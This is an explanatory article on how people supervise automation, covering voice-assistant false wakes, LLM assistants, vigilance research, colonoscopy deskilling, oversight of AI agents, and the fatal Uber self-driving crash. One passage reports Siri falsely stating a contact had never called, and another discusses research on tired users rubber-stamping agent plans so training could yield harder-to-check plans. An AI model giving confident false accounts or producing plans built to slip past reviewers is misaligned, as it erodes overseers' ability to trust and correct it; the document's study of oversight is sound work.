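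An owner can't easily learn what to avoid saying. Some confusions make sense, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri", but most of the false wakes Dubois and colleagues found occurred in fewer than a quarter of the times they played the same audio. Foreign or unclear speech seemed to cause more false wakes, which would put people with strong accents at a disadvantage. Steady noise without speech caused none in Schönherr and colleagues' tests, so a smart speaker in an empty house is unlikely to wake. Both studies are six years old, and manufacturers have changed their detectors since.

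### Lights, logs and codes

The indicator light is fairly reliable. Schönherr and colleagues found that the speakers sent sound only while the light was on, except for a Xiaomi speaker, which seemed to upload near misses without lighting up. On the Amazon and Google speakers that Dubois and colleagues tested, the light and the company's online log agreed for at least 96% of false wakes. Four times a speaker lit up but no entry appeared in the log, and in three of those cases the network traffic suggested it had sent sound.

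But a light is useful only to someone looking at it, and people buy these speakers so they don't have to look at anything. The light also comes on too late to prevent the first upload. When Amazon's servers rejected a false wake, the Echo had already sent one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. For most wake words, the servers also accepted about half of the false wakes, and those uploads could last ten seconds or more.

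The log lets owners check afterwards what a speaker recorded. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) shows one speaker's online portal, which lists recordings that the speaker made by mistake. In 2020, Amazon and Google let owners play back and delete their recordings, while Apple offered only deletion. In 2019, Nathan Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, and almost half did not know that the company kept their recordings and that they could review them. Only a quarter had ever reviewed any, and very few had deleted any.

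Owners can also reduce the risk in advance. They can switch the microphone off, but they must then walk over and switch it on again before giving a command. Google has let users adjust the sensitivity of its detector since April 2020, so households can choose their own balance between false wakes and missed commands. Amazon lets owners require a four-digit code before a spoken purchase.

A spoken confirmation gives weaker protection than a code. In 2018, a family's Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the speaker misidentified a word as "Alexa" and part of the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked "To whom?", matched background talk to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation, and interpreted more background talk as a yes. The family said they never heard the questions.

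Amazon called this an unlikely string of events, but unlikely events happen often when enough devices are in use. By 2019 it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If that many speakers each woke by mistake 0.9 times a day, a sequence that followed only one false wake in ten million would still occur about nine times a day. The questions didn't prevent the mistake because the device could take the same background talk that caused the first error as answers. Requiring a code or a tap on a phone would have stopped the message.

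### Recordings that reached other people

Most recordings that strangers heard came from companies that paid them to listen to samples and correct the transcriptions to improve speech recognition. Schönherr and colleagues recount that press reports about this in the summer of 2019 caused an uproar, and that many companies suspended the work. Some of the recordings contained intimate conversations, and the Guardian reported that contractors checking Siri's accuracy had overheard medical consultations and couples having sex, often after accidental activations. Apple apologised and limited such reviews to users who consented.

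At the start of 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action in which device owners alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations without a wake word and that Apple had disclosed them to outsiders. Owners could claim up to $20 per device. Apple denied wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court decided whether the claims were true. The settlement covered devices owned at any time since September 2014, which suggests how long a fault can continue when owners can see little sign of it.

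In 2023 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had failed to remove all the transcripts when parents asked it to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. A parent who checked the log and pressed "delete" had done everything the design allowed, but could not see that a written copy remained.

### Alexa+, Gemini and Siri AI

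Since 2025 the large companies have rebuilt their voice assistants on language models, which makes them less limited to fixed commands. Alexa+, which Amazon began testing in February 2025, can order takeaway food, book restaurants and rides, and schedule home repairs. It can also navigate websites and complete tasks in the background, according to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026) dates its wider release to February 2026. Google started replacing its older assistant with Gemini for Home in October 2025, and its Home app lets users describe an automation in ordinary words. Apple's Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026, according to Christoffel's *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (2026).

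Alexa+ can also carry out tasks on a schedule. In an example from BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*, a user tells it to lock the front door, turn off the living-room lights and lower the thermostat at about ten every night. This is closer to programming than to delegation because she chooses every step. But once she has approved the routine, it runs whether or not she is paying attention, and it may lock her out if she has stepped outside. Alexa+ also sends some messages unprompted, which do little harm if they are wrong. According to Business Today's *Amazon Alexa+ launches in India with AI powered features*, it can remind people of tasks, point out clashes in their schedules and alert them to price drops.

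MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* explains that users can put several tasks into one request. Its examples include "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday" and "Send all the photos from today to Eric". A user can move the meeting back, although other people may already have seen the change, but she can't take back photos sent to the wrong Eric. The second request therefore needs confirmation much more than the first. Siri has long read dictated messages back and asked whether to send them, but users can turn that step off. Business Today lists confirming orders among the features of Alexa+. BGR's *The Newest Amazon Alexa+ Upgrade Comes With 5 New Features* presents a saved address and payment card as a convenience for ordering a pizza. When those details are saved, the confirmation may be the only thing that prevents a purchase based on a misheard sentence.

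Reviewers found the new Siri useful but uneven. Apple had first promised it in 2024 and delayed it so long that it paid $250 million to settle a separate lawsuit from iPhone buyers. SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* reports that Siri worked more often than not, but with "plenty of misfires". In one success, it figured out what Japanese homework the reviewer had from a conversation with his tutor. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, written after the release, reports that Siri couldn't find the date on theatre tickets in the reviewer's email until he named the theatre.

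The most worrying error, though it looked minor, appears in Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*. The reviewer asked when a certain contact had last called, and Siri said it had no record of any calls from them, although there had been several in recent weeks. The reviewer attributed this to a shallow memory and wrote that he had not once caught Siri making things up. But someone who did not remember the calls would have believed the answer. Siri should have said that it could not search the call history.

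These are three reviewers' impressions of beta software, since Siri AI was still in beta after iOS 27 came out, and they don't provide an error rate. The evidence on Alexa+ is no firmer. Engadget reports that early users complained of inconsistent answers, delays and poor memory, but also that most people agreed it could handle many household tasks.

### What people expect of a voice

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford ran a series of experiments on how people treat computers. In one, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when they entered their ratings on that computer than when they used a different one, as if they were being polite to it. *Talking body* describes related experiments in which people viewed a computer more favourably when the experimenters called it a teammate, and preferred one that flattered them. In a 1997 experiment,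 people rated a tutoring program with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice, but rated the male voice as more informative about technical subjects. Nass and his colleagues concluded that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know that computers have no feelings. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors".

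*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* repeated the original politeness experiment as closely as possible and found no effect. It suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts this explanation and predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues. The failed replication also fits a simpler explanation, that the original effect was weak or due to chance. Running the same experiment on voice assistants now and repeating it in ten years would help to distinguish between these explanations.

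Reviews are more recent but weaker evidence that people judge a talking machine by its manners, which few would do with a web page. TechRadar's reviewer called Siri's information accurate but complained that its voice was stilted and had "no real personality". Engadget's writer said users' descriptions made Alexa+ sound like an "overly chatty neighbor".

A conversational voice may also lead people to expect the assistant to remember what they tell it, as a person would. BGR gives the example of a parent who tells Alexa+ on Tuesday that her daughter is allergic to peanuts. When she asks it on Friday to find a bakery for the birthday cake, it can take the allergy into account. A friend would almost certainly remember the allergy, so the parent may not think to mention it again. Given the complaints about the assistant's memory, she should remind Alexa+ of the allergy and tell the bakery herself.

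## Why people supervise automation poorly

A parent who reminds Alexa+ about a peanut allergy is supervising it, because she has given it a job and is watching for a mistake. People in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits have routinely done this kind of work, called supervisory control, for decades.

An operator who works a chemical plant's valves by hand reads the temperature because she needs it for her next adjustment. She soon sees the result, and the work keeps her in practice. Once the controls are automatic, she has no adjustment to make and less reason to look. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators monitor poorly because their attention fades and they trust a system that usually works. They also struggle to take over, because they have lost skill and no longer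 know what the process is doing.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss submarines. To test this, the Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step per second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and the volunteers pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

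People may miss more signals because they can no longer distinguish them from other movements, or because they have become less willing to report a doubtful one. Researchers can separate these explanations by also counting false reports, which fall when people become more reluctant to report. In a 1995 meta-analysis of later experiments, Judi See and colleagues found that the ability to distinguish signals from non-signals often did decline, by an amount that depended on the task.

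Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. She argued that an automatic alarm therefore has to look for unlikely faults. Mackworth's volunteers still caught about three-quarters of the jumps, which might be good enough for spotting damaged parcels but not for running a reactor. Bainbridge also doubted that the traditional practice of making operators write readings in a log kept them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

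### When one alarm in a hundred is real

An alarm saves the operator from staring at a display, but she still has to respond to it. Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm goes off for 95% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the safe ones. With these invented rates, a million cases produce the following results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
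| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of danger from 0.01% to 0.94%. But there are so many safe cases that even a 1% error rate produces 105 false alarms for each real one. An operator who dismisses every alarm is right more than 99% of the time. If she gets 50 alarms in a week, there is a 62% chance that none of them is real. Ignoring an alarm saves her some work and usually does no harm.

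Whether an operator is wrong to ignore alarms depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. If one alarm in 106 signals a real danger and each takes a minute to check, staff spend 106 minutes for every danger they find. That time is well spent if the danger is a gas leak, but not if it is a misfiled invoice. The operator does the checking, but the benefit goes mostly to other people and may not appear for months. Her employer therefore has to decide how many alarms she should check, because her own experience is a poor guide.

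A more sensitive detector that caught all 100 dangerous cases would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.7%. Adding a second check with the same error rates, like the second stage of a wake-word detector, would raise it to 47% if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. However, the two checks together would miss about ten dangerous cases instead of five.

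### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less than it needs because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It traced both to how people divide their attention, and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one.

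In an influential 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people kept a simulated aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the engines was their only job, they noticed most of the failures.

An operator with three tasks can't watch all of them closely, and it is sensible to pay less attention to an automated one that has worked for an hour. If she misses a failure, that doesn't prove she was complacent, because she may have checked as often as the failure rate seemed to justify. This may explain why intending to be careful helps so little. Parasuraman and Manzey found that these monitoring problems occur in experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not eliminate them.

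In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues described a later experiment that compared two ways an advisory system can fail. People diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process with the help of a computer, which gave correct advice several times and then gave either no advice or wrong advice. Both failures made diagnosis worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who get no advice know they have to find the fault themselves, whereas wrong advice looks just like the correct advice that came before it.

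### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. Bainbridge found it ironic that they then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains the loss of skill with an example from process control. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the output back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner after taking over. The expert may also be unable to tell whether the plant is still faulty or the last adjustment was misjudged. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over,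 so the task requires more skill than usual.

The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation, which researchers call situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over can't prepare this way, and a driver may have only a few seconds. Automatic controls can also hide a fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, for example, the controls may keep opening a valve to compensate, so the readings look normal until the valve can open no further.

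Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day using skills they had learned on the old equipment, but their successors would not have that experience. She thought skill was also a source of confidence and status. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

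### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose skill and awareness as a machine takes over, a more automated system should perform better in normal operation but leave its operators less prepared for a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize the meta-analysis, accept that its criteria for selecting experiments were reasonable.

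The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with how well people performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. In experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose or carried out an action, the averages were 0.68 and −0.90, though each was based on at most six experiments. People who have to choose the action themselves seem to stay better informed about the situation.

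These figures give the order of the results but not their size, so an engineer cannot use them to estimate how much slower a recovery would be. Also, most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same prediction on professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested their claim.

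Jamieson and Skraaning doubt such models more broadly because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. One experiment cannot establish that, but their result is a good reason not to assume that trained crews behave like students who have just learned a task. The lumberjack effect is better established for people with little training, and many people who now supervise AI systems are in that group.

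A display that makes the automation's reasoning easier to follow might reduce the harm. Slides hosted by NASA argue that such displays support situation awareness and could improve people's response to failures without losing the benefits of automation. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display mattered, but it had too few experiments to rule out an effect.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

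The best-known recent study of skill loss looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious areas on the screen. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they had got used to AI.

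The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

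The researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been hurried or tired. The real increase was probably larger, because the later count leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or the mix of patients could have affected the result.

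A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
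|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. The trial could still have missed a small loss, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

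Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

Even if the Polish result is correct, patients could still be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gained 8.1 points with AI and lost 6.0 without it, the gain would outweigh the loss when the clinic used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of patients. An overall gain also wouldn't help a patient whose doctor has to work without the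 software because of a computer failure.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

The operators Bainbridge described usually watched one plant, whose designers knew roughly what it would do. The user of an AI agent has to keep track of a plan that the agent may revise at any step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies rely on users to prevent harm but give them little help, and that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that the work requires.

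A person supervising an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than she can read them. She then gets one approval request after another, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve the great majority of such requests. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers found shortcuts for checking coding agents. Some treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, or assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for. People can also miss problems when they read everything. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, people saw each suggestion and mostly failed to notice the bias.

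Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's machines did not pose. Developers often train models on people's reactions, including their approvals. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans without checking them, training may produce more such plans, which are even harder to check. This hypothesis is plausible, but they have not shown that it has happened in a working product.

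The evidence cited for immediate overload is stronger than the evidence cited for lasting damage. The cited recordings showed reduced connectivity between brain regions while people wrote essays with a language model. This could mean only that the participants were doing less of the thinking at the time. It does not show that they had become worse at thinking without help. The colonoscopy studies test for that kind of decline more directly, but their results conflict.

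Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents change so quickly. They think better displays would help, but displays cannot give tired reviewers rest or remove their targets for completed tasks.

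Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between developers and employers. Developers can make users record their own judgement before they see the agent's, group related actions for review, and let software do checks that need no human judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between jobs, keep them practising the underlying work, and ensure that whoever approves an output does not benefit from it. Mitchell and colleagues present these measures as a list for further testing and expect that several will be needed together.

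### Do the remedies work?

The best evidence for making people think before they approve comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced agreement with wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the designs less, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

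Participants did this for only one session, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to the five-hundredth request. A reviewer who has to type a reason each time may soon write "looks fine", much as an operator can fill in a log without noticing the numbers. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and each reason takes 30 seconds to write, its user also spends 100 minutes a day writing them. Requiring a reason therefore makes most sense when the agent asks rarely and each decision is important.

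The evidence on practice without automation is mixed. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that occasionally giving control back to an operator can prevent complacency. But the Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

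One explanation is that the experiments measured attention to a machine, while the Polish study measured a skill. Another is that the doctors got little feedback. Bainbridge wrote that operators' knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback about how well that knowledge works, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually does not find out that day. Practice might protect doctors' skill better if they examined recorded cases and then saw what they had missed. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to think longer periods without AI might also help, but neither it nor the Polish study compared schedules.

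Rotation suits some jobs better than others. Mackworth's results favour short watches, and European airport rules normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. Each bag is a separate case, so a new screener can start at once. Supervising a long task by an AI agent is more like supervising Bainbridge's plant, where operators needed at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening. If reviewers changed every half-hour and each needed 15 minutes to catch up, the reviewer on duty would understand the task only half the time. Longer shifts with a proper handover would probably work better, though reviewers would tire somewhat.

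Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether its reviewer catches them. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors also make checking more rewarding. If an employer added 500 planted dangers to the 10,094 alarms in the earlier example, 5.6% of alarms would deserve a response instead of 0.94%. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if engineers artificially increased its failures. A system can reduce that risk by telling the reviewer immediately after each test that the error was planted. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking better.

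### Crews that supervise well

People can supervise automation well when they have training, time and help. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged many of the plane's systems. The aircraft's computers displayed a long series of faults and the procedure for each. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, more than the usual crew, and they kept the aircraft in a holding pattern for about 50 minutes while they worked through the procedures. They then landed with all 469 people unharmed.

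The failure was obvious, so nobody had to detect it after hours of watching an empty display. The pilots had rehearsed emergencies and could share the work of flying, reading and checking. They also had time to question a procedure that did not fit the damage. Their response agrees with Shneiderman's view that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, but it also shows that rehearsal can prepare them for more than a fixed list of faults. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

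Such preparation is expensive, and people get less practice from ordinary work as the automation improves. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony. She thought that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one.

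Bainbridge preferred an automatic shutdown to a human takeover where stopping is simple and inexpensive. Software that sorts invoices can usually stop partway through, unlike an aircraft in flight. Its designer can make it halt when a total fails to match, leave the records unchanged and show the user where it stopped. The user can then take 15 minutes to work out what happened, as Bainbridge's operators did before their shifts.

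## Self-driving cars and the person who must take over

Unlike software that sorts invoices, a car on a motorway cannot stop in its lane and wait while its user works out what went wrong. Someone has to keep driving, or at least bring the car to a safe place, so designers and regulators of automated cars must decide who does this and how much warning a person gets.

### Three duties and six levels

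Engineers and regulators mostly use the levels of driving automation in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It defines the levels by how the user and the system divide three duties: controlling steering and speed, watching the road, and taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, which is called being the fallback.

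| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

A Level 4 car can drive itself only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car, which nobody sells, could drive itself anywhere a person can drive.

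The most important boundary for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. A typical Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance in a traffic jam. The driver has to watch throughout and be ready to take control "with or without warning", as the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation puts it in *levels of automation*. At Level 3 she becomes a "fallback-ready user", in the standard's term. She may read or watch a film but not sleep, because she has to take over when the car asks her to.

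The car may move in exactly the same way at Level 2 and Level 3, but the driver's job differs. At Level 2 she must watch the road constantly, the kind of task that Mackworth's volunteers did badly after half an hour. At Level 3 she doesn't have to watch, but she must be ready to take over when the car alerts her.

The levels describe what a driver is supposed to do. In an earlier edition, SAE International (2018) gave the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control manages her speed. She still has the role of driver even though she is neglecting it.

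### Operating conditions

Most systems work only within an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, places and weather their makers designed them for. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the limits Uber set for its test cars in Arizona. The cars could drive themselves only on routes Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow.

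The software enforced the first limit by not starting anywhere else, but the person in the car had to enforce the weather limit. The weather limit was therefore weaker, since it depended on the person noticing the rain.

Many takeovers happen at the edge of these conditions. When an Uber car was about to leave its mapped area, it sounded an early alert, then a second one as it handed over control, and slowed down if nobody responded. If a sensor failed, the alert came only as the system switched off. Designers can therefore warn drivers well before the end of a route, but not before a sensor fails.

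### From the alert to the first touch of the wheel

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway detects roadworks ahead and sounds an alert. The driver hears it, stops reading and looks up. She then has to understand the scene, including which lane is closing and whether anyone is beside her. While she decides whether to brake or change lanes, she puts down her phone and moves her hands and feet to the controls, and then she steers or brakes. In a Level 2 car there may be no alert, so she has to notice the roadworks herself.

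Researchers call the interval between the alert (or the hazard, if there is no alert) and the driver's first action the take-over time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres every second, which gives these distances:

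| Average take-over time | Seconds | Metres at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest in any condition | 0.69 | 23 |
| Mean, no handheld device | 2.54 | 85 |
| Mean, all conditions | 2.72 | 91 |
| Mean, handheld device | 3.61 | 120 |
| Longest in any condition | 19.79 | 660 |

The car travels these distances before it starts to slow down. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would add 79 metres, so a driver with the mean time would need about 170 metres to stop.

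In studies that compared drivers with and without a handheld device, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover, or 44 metres of travel. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with an audible alert than with a purely visual one, although only a few studies tested this. People were one second faster the second time they took over. An owner who has to take over once a month probably responds more like a first-timer than like someone with recent practice.

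The longest average take-over time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were in no hurry. In general, people took longer when they had more time available. Take-over time therefore reflects both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. A designer who gives drivers 10 seconds cannot assume they will be ready after three.

Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. In the countdown experiment the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, and across all the studies, conditions with longer averages had much more variation between drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions come from these slow outliers. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, only five used real cars, and the participants knew they were in a study about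 automated driving, so drivers on a dull commute may well be slower.

### Why a fast reaction can be a poor one

The meta-analysis measured when drivers first acted, not whether they did the right thing. A startled driver can grab the wheel within a second and swerve into a car she has not seen, when it would have been better to take another second to check her mirrors.

Drivers also take longer to regain full control than to put their hands on the wheel. In a simulator experiment that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 120 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Imperfect steering over that distance can be harmless on an empty road, but drivers need to steer well through roadworks.

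A newer meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) covered both the quality and the timing of takeovers in 51 experiments. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else, especially if it used their eyes and hands, as driving does. There was only weak evidence that shorter warnings did harm, and displays that gave drivers extra information during the takeover made no difference.

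The United Nations regulation for Level 3 systems normally gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins an emergency stop. One of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss also considered 10 seconds adequate. The car must therefore be able to drive safely for those 10 seconds and then stop by itself if the driver does not respond, so the driver is not the only fallback at Level 3.

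### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. It was the first time an automated test car had killed a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to supervise it.

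The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | The software's response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | Changes the object to a stationary vehicle |
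| 3.9 | Predicts that the vehicle will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Changes it to a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Changes it to an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Changes it to a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and suppresses braking for a second |
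| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

As a woman walked steadily across the road, the software kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as something new, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

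Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for nothing. During the delay, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if braking within limits Uber had set could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. In terms of Horvitz's rule for when software should act, Uber had raised the threshold for braking because it counted on a person to act when the software didn't.

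Volvo's emergency braking could have covered some of them, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two systems used radar on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

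### What the operator was doing

Vasquez was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed a phone. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her last look down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

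Vasquez reacted about a second after she looked up, faster than the average in most take-over experiments but too late to help. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

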